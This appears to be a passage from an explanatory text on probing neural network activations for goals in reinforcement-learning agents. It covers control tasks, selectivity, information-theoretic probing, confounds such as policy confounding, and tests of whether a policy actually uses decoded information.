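Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise labels by itself. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags more likely, and used it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo, the language model they probed, could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task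 minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden-layer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and it could memorise far more. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right.

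Hewitt and Liang also tried other ways of restricting the probes. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights each increased selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not consistently increase selectivity. In a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

Restricting the probe can lower its accuracy when the real task is harder. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe was 89.0% accurate, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. The hidden-layer probe also scored 93.0% on its control task, so its selectivity was slightly negative. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the simpler probe missed information in the representations, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a hidden layer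 may sometimes be the better choice.

Selectivity also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. It was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second, so the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may arise because a probe can memorise more easily from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that this leaves open which layer represents parts of speech better.

### A control task for goals

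The same idea works for a target on an 8×8 board. Suppose the real task is to predict the target's quadrant. In the control task, each of the 64 cells has one of four labels, chosen at random and fixed across episodes. The target appears in every cell in both the training and the test episodes, so a probe can succeed at the control task by memorising each cell's label.

Suppose that the activations contain the target's coordinates x and y, each from 1 to 8. Measured from the centre of the board, they are u = x − 4.5 and v = y − 4.5. A linear probe can then use these scores:

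- upper right: u + v
- upper left: −u + v
- lower right: u − v
- lower left: −u − v

The correct quadrant always has the highest score. For a target at (7, 2), u is 2.5 and v is −2.5. The scores are then 0, −5, 5 and 0, so the probe predicts "lower right".

This probe has high selectivity because it does poorly on the control task. Its linear scores divide the board into at most four convex regions, so if it gives two cells the same label, it gives that label to every cell on the straight line between them. Random labels often break this rule. For three adjacent cells in a row or column, the probability that the outer two share a label and the middle one differs is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The board has 96 such triples, so about 18 of them will break the rule. Always predicting the most common label would be right for about 31% of the cells on a typical board, and the best linear probe can do only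 somewhat better.

Now suppose that the activations use a one-hot code instead. There are 64 of them, one for each cell, and only the one for the target's cell is 1. The others are 0. The score for label k is then a single weight plus the bias:

l_k = w_k[cell] + b_k

Training can set this weight separately for each cell, so 256 weights are enough to fit any labelling. The probe gets 100% accuracy on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero even though the code records the target perfectly.

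Selectivity thus measures whether the arrangement of the activations suits the real labels better than arbitrary ones, not whether the target's location is present. Coordinates suit quadrant labels better because they place the cells of a quadrant next to each other, while a one-hot code does not because it keeps all cells equally far apart. High selectivity also doesn't show that the agent computed anything, because if the coordinates come straight from the observation, a probe on the observation is just as selective.

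Selectivity also depends on the choice of labels. If the real task is to name the target's exact cell and the control task only shuffles the 64 cell names, selectivity is zero however the activations encode the cell, because the probe can do equally well on the control task by shuffling its weight vectors in the same way.

Another test leaves some cells out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on 48 cells should still get the quadrant right for most of the other 16 if the code uses coordinates, but with the one-hot code it would have to guess, since the weights for those cells were never trained. This also tests the form of the code, not whether the agent produced it.

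Lovering and colleagues adapted the control task to Hex by scrambling the board instead of the labels. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, then trained probes to predict the original labels from the network's activations on the scrambled boards. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well with or without scrambling because it could rearrange its weights to match. Any selectivity in later layers must therefore come from the network's processing. Selectivity was high for patterns that could win immediately and slightly lower for the others. This control does not distinguish learned processing from what is built into the architecture, because an untrained network whose units combine only neighbouring cells would also respond differently to scrambled boards.

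### Should one use the most accurate probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes and argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

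H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when the activations are known. For four equally likely quadrants, H(T) is 2 bits. H(T | R) is impossible to compute directly in practice, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than it. This gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, the activations contain at least 1.5 bits of information about the quadrant. A better probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits, raises this bound to 1.9 bits. A weaker probe gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between the probe having learned the task and the activations containing the answer.

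They also object to control tasks. The best way to solve one is with a lookup table that returns the memorised label for each known word, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same probe errors. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often tagged words in company names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues that ELMo had not combined: the word ended in "s" and was part of a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead researchers about what the network encodes.

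Instead of control tasks, they propose control functions, which remove part of the information from the activations. The gain is the information lost in this way:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Their control functions reduced the activations of BERT, another language model, to information about the word alone, without its context. With the stronger of the two controls, the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages and never exceeded 9% of H(T). For an agent with memory, a control function could reduce the activations to the current observation, so that the gain would measure what the memory adds, much as a comparison with an observation baseline does.

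Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this approach. If the activations preserve the input, they contain exactly as much information about any label as the input does. A perfect probe would then score the same on the observations, the untrained copy and the trained agent, so we could learn about the mazes from its score but not about the agent.

Some of the estimated gains were negative, as low as −4.2%. True gains can't be negative, so even these strong probes failed to extract everything from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes can reveal how accessible information is, and they call for a proper definition of ease of extraction. Belinkov describes one attempt at this, Voita and Titov's minimum description length. It estimates how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for both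 the probe's performance and its complexity.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They write the probe's loss as:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL term is the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible predictions. A low loss can come from more information in the activations or from a smaller shortfall, which has been interpreted as the probe having learned the task. When two networks are compared, the one with the lower loss may therefore just suit the probe better. But the shortfall is never negative, so a sufficiently low loss always requires informative activations, as Pimentel and colleagues correctly argue.

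Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give little support to their further claim that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider these correlations high because they are similar to those between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are also below 0.18.

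The best probe for a goal depends largely on whether the agent can see the target. If the agent has to remember the target, as MERLIN did, its activations may not contain that information at all, and a strong probe is the best way to find out. If the target is in the current input, we usually know beforehand that the activations contain it, so a restricted probe with good baselines is more useful because it can show whether the network has made the target easier to extract.

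### A Craftax agent that did not beat the baseline

*Searching for Goals*, by the Sokoban study's first author, Bush, looks for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements, which require it to gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters while staying alive. Its policy is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that processes a buffer of past observations and was trained for 1 billion steps.

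Bush hoped to redirect the agent by changing its activations, which might change its behavior over a long period if the agent kept track of its current goal there. Bush trained linear probes to predict candidate goals, including intermediate ones that would help the agent reach its achievements. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation. Bush explains that the agent's next step is often clear from the observation and its inventory. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

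In a second approach, Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while strongly penalising changes to the weights. Bush then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured its rewards over 1,000 episodes. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. With 50,000 transplanted weights, the agent hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water, depending on which copy the weights came from.

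Bush interprets this as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes", direct associations between situations and actions. On this view, the transplanted weights strengthen some of these reflexes rather than setting a new destination for a general planning process. The weights also seemed specific to each goal, so one could not aim a common set at an arbitrary new goal.

The experiment provides less evidence about the original agent, because the transplanted weights came from the extra training, which the penalty encouraged to change as little as possible. The result shows that a small change is enough to produce each new behaviour, but not that the original agent had a separate component for each goal. Bush also considers it inconclusive whether the agent contains goal information that could be used to control it.

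Bush concludes from the probes that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent therefore does not appear to represent explicit goals. The second claim does not follow from the first, because no agent's activations contain more information about goals than all its observations together, whether or not it has a goal. The probes could still have found goals in a more accessible form than in the observation, or goals that the agent remembered from earlier observations. But the baseline accuracy was already high, so either would have been hard to detect.

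An agent could copy the target's coordinates from its observation into two of its activations and then always walk towards the coordinates stored there. This agent would represent its goal explicitly, and changing those two activations would send it somewhere else. A linear probe for the target's quadrant would score 100% on both the activations and the observation, so we can't use equal scores to distinguish this agent from one that has no goal representation.

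The failed steering is somewhat better evidence for Bush's conclusion, since steering would work on the imagined agent if the probe had found the right two activations. But in Craftax, a probe for "hunt a cow" could instead rely on activations that indicate a nearby cow or low food, and changing those might not change the agent's goal even if it has one. The agent might also encode its goals non-linearly, or pursue goals that were not among the candidates. The results are evidence against goals that these probes can easily read and steer, but the agent could still represent goals in other ways.

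A more informative test would use moments when the current observation doesn't determine the goal. For example, one could collect pairs of moments with the same observation and inventory, but where the agent then acts differently because of what happened earlier. A probe on the current observation would have to give the same output for both moments in a pair. If a probe on the activations could distinguish them in new episodes, the agent's memory would contain information about its next goal that the current observation does not.

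## Does the probe find the goal or something that usually goes with it?

A probe for "hunt a cow" may detect a nearby cow instead of the agent's goal. The cow's presence is then a confound, a variable that correlates with the goal in the data and could explain the probe's success. Limiting the probe's size doesn't remove confounds, because they can be as easy to decode as the goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which may detect word frequency instead because some parts of speech are more frequent than others.

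Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be without any examples of its target. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they trained a linear probe on ResNet-50 using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images that this probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to detect those images. Although trained without images of the object, the second probes were on average 74% accurate at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

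The researchers conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlates. The experiment may overstate this, because an image that the first probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, and the network may respond similarly to cows and horses. The second probe could then have learned part of what the network uses to recognise horses.

### A target that hardly moves

Suppose a maze has 25×25 squares and the target always lies in the 5×5 block in the upper right corner. A probe can predict the centre of the block every time, without using the activations, and its average error will be 2.4 squares (1.2 along each axis). If the target could be anywhere in the maze, always predicting the centre of the maze would give an average error of about 12.5 squares.

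A probe with an average error of 2.3 squares would be barely better than a constant guess, though its error would look excellent next to 12.5. Limiting the probe's size doesn't stop it from learning a constant guess, which needs only two biases. Testing on held-out levels doesn't help either if the target is in the same corner there. On levels where the target can be anywhere, the same guess would be off by about 20.5 squares.

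A constant guess would score an R² of zero, but a guess that varies with the target for the wrong reason could still score well. A likely example is a guess based on the agent's own position. If the agent starts 20 steps from the target and walks straight to it, its distance before each move falls by one each time, from 20 to 1. A probe that gives the agent's position as the target's would therefore be wrong by 10.5 squares on average, and by an average of only 3 squares over the last five moves.

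### Habits that make variables coincide

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the general problem policy confounding. An agent's policy determines which situations it visits, and variables can be correlated in those situations even though nothing in the environment links them. The paper demonstrates this in a maze with a green end and a purple end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates the correct end. It earns 1 point for reaching that end and loses 1 for reaching the other. It can always observe its location, but it has to remember the signal.

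A trained agent takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once it is on the green route, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location shows what the signal must have been. Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, which stands for setting a variable from outside:

R(location = green end) = +1

R(do(location = green end)) = +1 or −1

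In the first line, the agent plays as usual and reaches the green end only after a green signal. In the second, someone places the agent at the green end regardless of the signal, so the reward could take either value.

To check whether agents rely on this shortcut, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's play, got worse at this version once they had settled on their routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older play, kept performing optimally when the store held 100,000 experiences, but got worse when it held only the last 10,000.

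On the usual routes, the agent's location is enough to predict the signal, so a probe for the signal could be perfectly accurate even if the network no longer represented the signal. An observation baseline would reveal this, since the agent observes its location. But if the agent had to track its location internally, the probe could beat the baseline without having found the signal.

An agent can also act on the confound itself. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an imaginary robot that fetches coffee and makes copies, and normally enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the usual corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. On ordinary days, a probe for the robot's current errand could succeed by detecting that the robot is in the printer room. The probe would then have found something that directs the robot's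 behaviour, but not a stored errand.

Some training methods can reduce such habits. Suau found that agents coped better with unusual routes if their training used the advantage function, which subtracts a situation's average value from the value of the action taken. This gives more weight to rare combinations of situation and action. In the maze with the ice, replacing 20% of actions with random ones during training prevented the PPO agents' decline, but random actions were not enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

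### Data from random play

A researcher who has to study an agent as it is can instead change the data for the probe. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares probes on an agent's own play with probes on random play. In its tasks, each symbol in a sequence moves a hidden automaton, a simple machine with a few states, to its next state according to fixed rules. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees all the symbols but never the state, and it earns a reward if the automaton ends in certain states.

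In one task, the symbols are binary digits and the state is the remainder when the number formed so far is divided by five. A linear probe achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state on the agent's own play, but only 0.26 on random play. The study attributes such differences to the agent's influence on which states occur. On average, at least 93% of the states occurred in the agents' own play, so the problem was mainly that some were much more common than others.

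The effect on the study's overall results was smaller. Of 153 randomly generated automata, 106 had a recovery below 0.5 on the agents' own play, which the study counts as a failure to learn the state. The number rose to 112 on random play, where ten more automata fell below 0.5 and four no longer did. Among the hand-picked tasks, fully decodable states remained fully decodable, and the probe for a checksum task stayed at chance. The kind of play therefore mattered most for partial successes.

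The probe may score lower on random play even if the first score was not inflated, because random play contains sequences that were rare in training, and the network may track the state less well on them. This is less of a concern here than in most environments, since half of the symbols were random anyway. One could check by reweighting the agent's own play so that all states are equally common. If the score then fell to its level on random play, uneven state frequencies would be the likely cause of the difference.

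### Keeping only successful episodes

When an agent succeeds, its chosen destination matches its goal, so a probe can predict the goal by reading only the choice. Suppose an agent at a junction no longer stores the target, only the turn it is about to make, and that turn is correct in 70% of episodes. A probe that reads this turn predicts the correct turn with 70% accuracy across all episodes, but with 100% accuracy if the researcher keeps only the successful ones. In both cases, the activations contain no information about the target beyond the agent's choice.

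Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, report a rise of this kind. Their agent sees a cue for left or right, then walks down a corridor past markers called runes. Depending on its type, a rune can invert the cue, cancel the next rune or repeat the previous one. At the junction, the agent must make the turn that results from applying the runes to the cue.

Shchendrigin and colleagues trained linear probes at the junction to predict the required turn and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for left and right. A probe on the recurrent state scored 0.70 when trained and tested on all episodes, and 0.87 when trained and tested only on successful ones. For a probe on the policy's input activations, the same restriction raised the score from 0.64 to 0.89. They conclude that the policy's input encodes the required turn in successful episodes. But in those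 episodes the required turn is also the agent's next action at the junction, so the probe may have decoded the action instead.

The size of the rise is puzzling. The same agents had a success rate of 1.00 on this task in a separate test with 300 episodes per agent, so filtering for success should remove almost no episodes and barely change a probe's score. The paper does not state how many episodes the filter removed, and the test sets were small, with about 32 episodes per agent before filtering. The rise is therefore a poor estimate of how much selecting successful episodes inflates a probe's accuracy.

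The same ambiguity affects MERLIN's T-maze probe, which used no failed episodes, and the Leela probe, which used only puzzles the network had solved.

### A forecast is not an aim

Researchers label an agent's intended outcome by what the agent later did, so a probe can predict the label without detecting a goal. For example, OpenAI Five's hidden state contained predictions of losing its own buildings, an outcome it was not trying to bring about.

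*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a way to separate intended outcomes from foreseen side effects. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Bob expects both events, so a probe might predict both equally well from his brain activity.

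Their definition builds on an earlier one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which starts from the simpler intuition that an agent who intends an outcome would not have acted if the action could not affect it. By itself, this test has trouble when either of two reasons would be enough for the agent to act. A man who plants a bomb to kill two people would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, so by this test he intended neither death. Both definitions therefore consider sets of outcomes together. Ward and colleagues object that the earlier definition can count an outcome as intended even if the agent does not believe it can influence that outcome.

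In a simulator, researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test directly to an agent. If OpenAI Five's characters are walking towards a tower, the researchers could ensure that it will fall without the characters' help and see whether they turn back. Ward and colleagues show that a purely behavioural version of their definition matches the one based on the agent's beliefs if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it adapts well to such changes. Trained networks often don't adapt well, so a team with a fixed habit of attacking might keep walking, and the test would wrongly suggest that it had never aimed to destroy the tower.

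Information about the future can also appear in a network that is not preparing for it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of why a language model's activations contain information about later tokens. The model may compute something now because it will help with later tokens ("pre-caching"), or whatever helps with the next token may happen to be useful later as well ("breadcrumbs"). The researchers tested these explanations with "myopic" training, which stops later predictions from influencing what the model learns to compute at earlier tokens. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

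Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another source in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for some positions may also run at others where it isn't useful. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and estimated how much two mechanisms contributed to its representations of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.9 to 9.9 for shared weights and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, in which the model computes information for use at later positions. Recurrent agents also reuse their weights at every step, so they might likewise compute information about a later event when they do not need it.

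A simpler possibility is that the probe decodes the agent's next action. When a Sokoban player is about to push a box, the direction the box will move is the same as the player's next move. To check, researchers can report accuracy separately for events one step away, five steps away and so on. They can also compare the probe with a baseline that receives the agent's position and next action. In the rune maze, probing between the last rune and the junction would be enough, because the agent's next move there is forward whichever turn is required.

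### Separating the target from its correlates

Suppose the target and the agent are on the same side of the maze in 90% of the data. A probe that reads the target and one that reads the agent's position then get similar scores, but other data can tell them apart:

| Test data | Probe reads the target | Probe reads the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in 90% of cases | 100% | 90% |
| Same side in 50% of cases | 100% | 50% |
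| Never on the same side | 100% | 10% or less |

A probe that always outputs the agent's side scores 0% in the last row, and only a noisy one would score higher. Low accuracy on these cases is the clearest sign of a confound.

Shchendrigin and colleagues balanced their data in this way in a maze with a chain of corridors, each with a new cue. They tested whether the agent's activations still contained the previous cue. To keep a probe from inferring it from the current cue, they made all four pairs of previous and current cue equally common and trained a separate probe for each value of the current cue. The probes on the recurrent state scored 0.99, compared with 0.48 with shuffled labels, which is about chance. The researchers did not filter these episodes by success.

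Another method is to leave some combinations of target and agent position out of the probe's training data. If each can be in any of four quadrants, there are 16 combinations. The researcher could train the probe on the 12 in which the quadrants differ and test it on the other four. A probe that uses only the agent's position can learn at most that the target is in a different quadrant. If the combinations are equally common, it would be right in a third of the training cases and none of the test cases. A probe that uses information about the target's position should do well on both.

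Langosco and colleagues studied behaviour by designing levels that separate the target from features that usually accompany it, and the same levels could be used to test probes. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line was in the way. In the training mazes, a probe for the line's position might only detect something yellow, and testing it in mazes with both objects would show whether it does.

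Training the agent on such levels can change what it learns. In the platform game, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In the cheese maze, the agent kept using location as a substitute until the researchers made the region where the cheese could appear quite large. To learn about an existing agent, the researcher should keep its weights fixed and change only the levels used for the probe.

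The platform game also shows that one agent can contain several correlates of the target. Besides the policy, training produced a critic, which estimates future reward. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, while the policy kept moving right. A probe could therefore find the place where the critic's estimate is highest, even though the policy does not stop there.

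Failed episodes are useful because the agent ends up somewhere other than its target. Episodes in which the agent changes course also help. If a probe's prediction changes before the agent turns, the probe cannot be relying only on the agent's position and direction. It might still be detecting a forecast of the agent's movement rather than its goal, for instance if an approaching enemy makes a retreat likely. When such cases are rare, researchers can create them by pushing the agent off its route, as the ice did, or by starting it in an unusual place.

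A probe can also fail on unfamiliar levels without having relied on a confound. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained probes in corridors of length 20 and tested them without retraining in corridors of length 50. The probe for the current cue still scored 0.95, but the one for the previous cue fell to 0.52. A new probe trained at length 50 scored 0.98, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. It is therefore worth training a second probe on the new levels before concluding that the first relied on a confound, as long as those levels separate the target from its correlates.

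## Why can a goal be decodable without the policy using it?

Data that separate the target from its correlates can show that a probe decodes the target itself, but the policy may still not use that information. A probe can use anything in the activations, while the agent's moves depend only on the parts that the rest of the network uses.

### A two-unit agent

Consider an agent whose hidden state has just two numbers, g and c. The first is +1 if the target is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second records in the same way which side a corridor opens on. The policy computes

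s = 0 · g + 1 · c

and moves right if s is positive and left if it is negative. A probe with weights (1, 0) and no bias predicts the target's side. There are four possible situations:

| Target | Corridor | (g, c) | Probe's prediction | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | (+1, +1) | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | (+1, −1) | Right | Left |
| Left | Right | (−1, +1) | Left | Right |
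| Left | Left | (−1, −1) | Left | Left |

The probe is correct in every row. The policy gives g a weight of zero, so flipping g changes no move, while flipping c reverses every move.

Suppose the corridor always opened towards the target in the training mazes, so that only the first and last rows occurred. An agent that follows the corridor would always go to the target's side, just as if it were heading for the target, and a probe could read that side from its hidden state without error. In mazes where the corridor's direction is independent of the target's side, the probe is still always correct, but the agent picks the target's side only half the time.

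Reward could not have prevented this, because a policy that read g instead of c would have received the same reward in training. The mouse that ran to the upper right corner may also have had the cheese's location in its activations. A researcher who decoded that location before deployment could have been falsely reassured that the mouse was pursuing the cheese.

In the training mazes, c is confounded with g, so a probe with weights (0, 1) or (½, ½) would be just as accurate as one that reads g. Training the probe on all four situations would rule out those weights, but the policy would still ignore g.

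### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property on a particular input.

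A successful probe shows only that the activations carry information about a property. To test for Use, Harding would reduce that information while leaving information about other properties roughly unchanged, then check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If an agent uses information about which side the target is on, erasing it should make the agent choose the wrong side about half the time. If the agent stopped moving instead, the change would probably have damaged something else.

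Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, if they do. Harding therefore requires the information to decrease for every plausible probe, and suggests training several probes to approximate this.

The test for Misrepresentation is to correct activations that represent the property incorrectly and see whether performance improves. For example, an agent might go to the lower left because its activations represent the cheese as being there when it is really in the lower right. Correcting the activations should make the agent go to the cheese.

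In the two-unit agent, g meets the Information criterion but not the other two criteria. Erasing g does not change the agent's actions, and neither would correcting it if it were wrong.

It is less clear what c represents. In the training mazes it also carries perfect information about the target, and erasing it would leave the agent guessing, so it seems to meet Information and Use for both the target's side and the corridor's. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. For this agent, the answer is the corridor's side, because the agent follows the corridor even in mazes where the corridor opens away from the target.

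### Why unused information persists

One source of unused information is the input. In many networks, each layer adds its result to the activations it received:

h_next = h + f(h)

Information from the input stays in h unless a layer cancels it, and training may not lead any layer to do so. In the two-unit agent, s does not depend on g, so the gradient of the policy's training loss with respect to g is zero. Training on this loss therefore does not change the weights that produce g, although a general penalty on large weights would slowly shrink them.

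Information can also be a by-product of a computation that is useful elsewhere, as in the Othello network that Rofin and colleagues studied. A recurrent agent that uses the target's side only at a junction may keep computing it in a corridor where the only sensible move is forward.

In many agents, some information serves only the critic, the part that estimates future reward. The critic and the policy (also called the actor) often share their early layers. Suppose that reaching the target earns a reward of 1, discounted by 1% per step. The correct estimate n steps away is

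V = 0.99ⁿ

which is about 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.61 at 50. The critic needs the distance to the target, so training will tend to put it in the shared layers. A policy that reaches the target by following the left-hand wall never needs it. A probe on the shared layers would find the distance all the same.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) studied how the actor and critic differ in the information they need. In one example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest sufficient representation for the actor has only two values, one for each action. The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts are left.

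They then trained agents on a set of video games, with the actor and critic either sharing a representation or using separate ones. Compared with the shared representation, the separate actor representation contained 20% less information about which level the agent was in, and the separate critic representation contained 35% more. Information connecting one time step to the next fell by 96% in the actor's representation and rose by 324% in the critic's. These differences suggest that a shared network carries a good deal of information that only the critic needs. But information about future reward rose in both, by 37% for the actor and 41% for the critic, so finding it in a shared layer doesn't show that it is there only for the critic.

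The critic does not choose moves after training, but it influences what the policy learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's training signal dominates, the shared layers may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy.

Finally, a probe may read a direction in the activations that later layers do not. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and v is a direction with W v = 0, then

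W (h + a v) = W h

for any number a. Moving the activations along v changes nothing in the next layer. A layer that passes 256 activations to 64 units has at least 192 independent directions of this kind, and a probe can use all of them. In networks where each layer adds to the previous activations, a later layer might still read v, so one would have to check them all. Unread directions are one possible reason why adding accurate probes' weight vectors failed to redirect the Craftax agent.

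### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not require. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

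They then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict tense on separate sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
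|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Trained from scratch | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Trained from scratch | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Trained from scratch | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless barely affected the probes, changing their results by at most 2.7 points across all four types of network with pretrained word vectors. Replacing those vectors with ones trained from scratch had a much larger effect. A large part of the information therefore came from the input, though some remained even with the new vectors.

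A constant property is a slightly odd test, because the network never encounters variation it could learn to discard. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task in which a useless property varied. The network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c after the first position in a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the c considerably better than chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

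Another experiment varied the size of the network's representation between 10 and 600 units. Networks with smaller representations did about equally well on the task, but the probe's accuracy fell. This suggests that networks keep useless information partly because they have spare capacity, as large agents usually do.

The researchers showed that a probe can find a property even when the task doesn't require it. A network can still rely on such a property, as the corner-seeking mouse demonstrates. The researchers did not alter any activations, so they did not show directly that the networks did not use the tense or the letter c.

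One could apply the same control to goals by training a second agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese but rewarding it only for reaching the upper right corner. If a probe decoded the cheese's location equally well from this agent's activations, its accuracy on the original agent would be little evidence that the original agent uses that location.

### Removing the units that a probe finds useful

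In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested four image classifiers to see whether the units that are good for decoding a class are also the ones the network needs to recognise it. For each class, such as "bookcase", they divided the units of every layer into 16 equal groups by how active each unit was overall and how much more strongly it responded to that class than to others.

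They trained a linear probe on each group of activations. Separately, they ablated each group by setting its activations to zero, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

The units that supported accurate probes overlapped only partly with those whose removal impaired classification. Probes were most accurate on groups of units that responded much more strongly or much more weakly to the class than to others. Ablation did the most damage when a group was both selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing such a group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while removing any one group never lowered "junco", a bird, by more than 60. Many other groups supported accurate probes, but removing them had little effect. In two of the four networks, removing some less selective groups also did damage.

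The experiment may understate how much the networks use units with low activations, because setting an activation to zero changes little if it was already close to zero. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on pictures of the class in question, such as bookcases, where a unit that responds mainly to other classes may be almost inactive. That unit could still be important on a picture of a chair, where its activity might stop the network from answering "bookcase".

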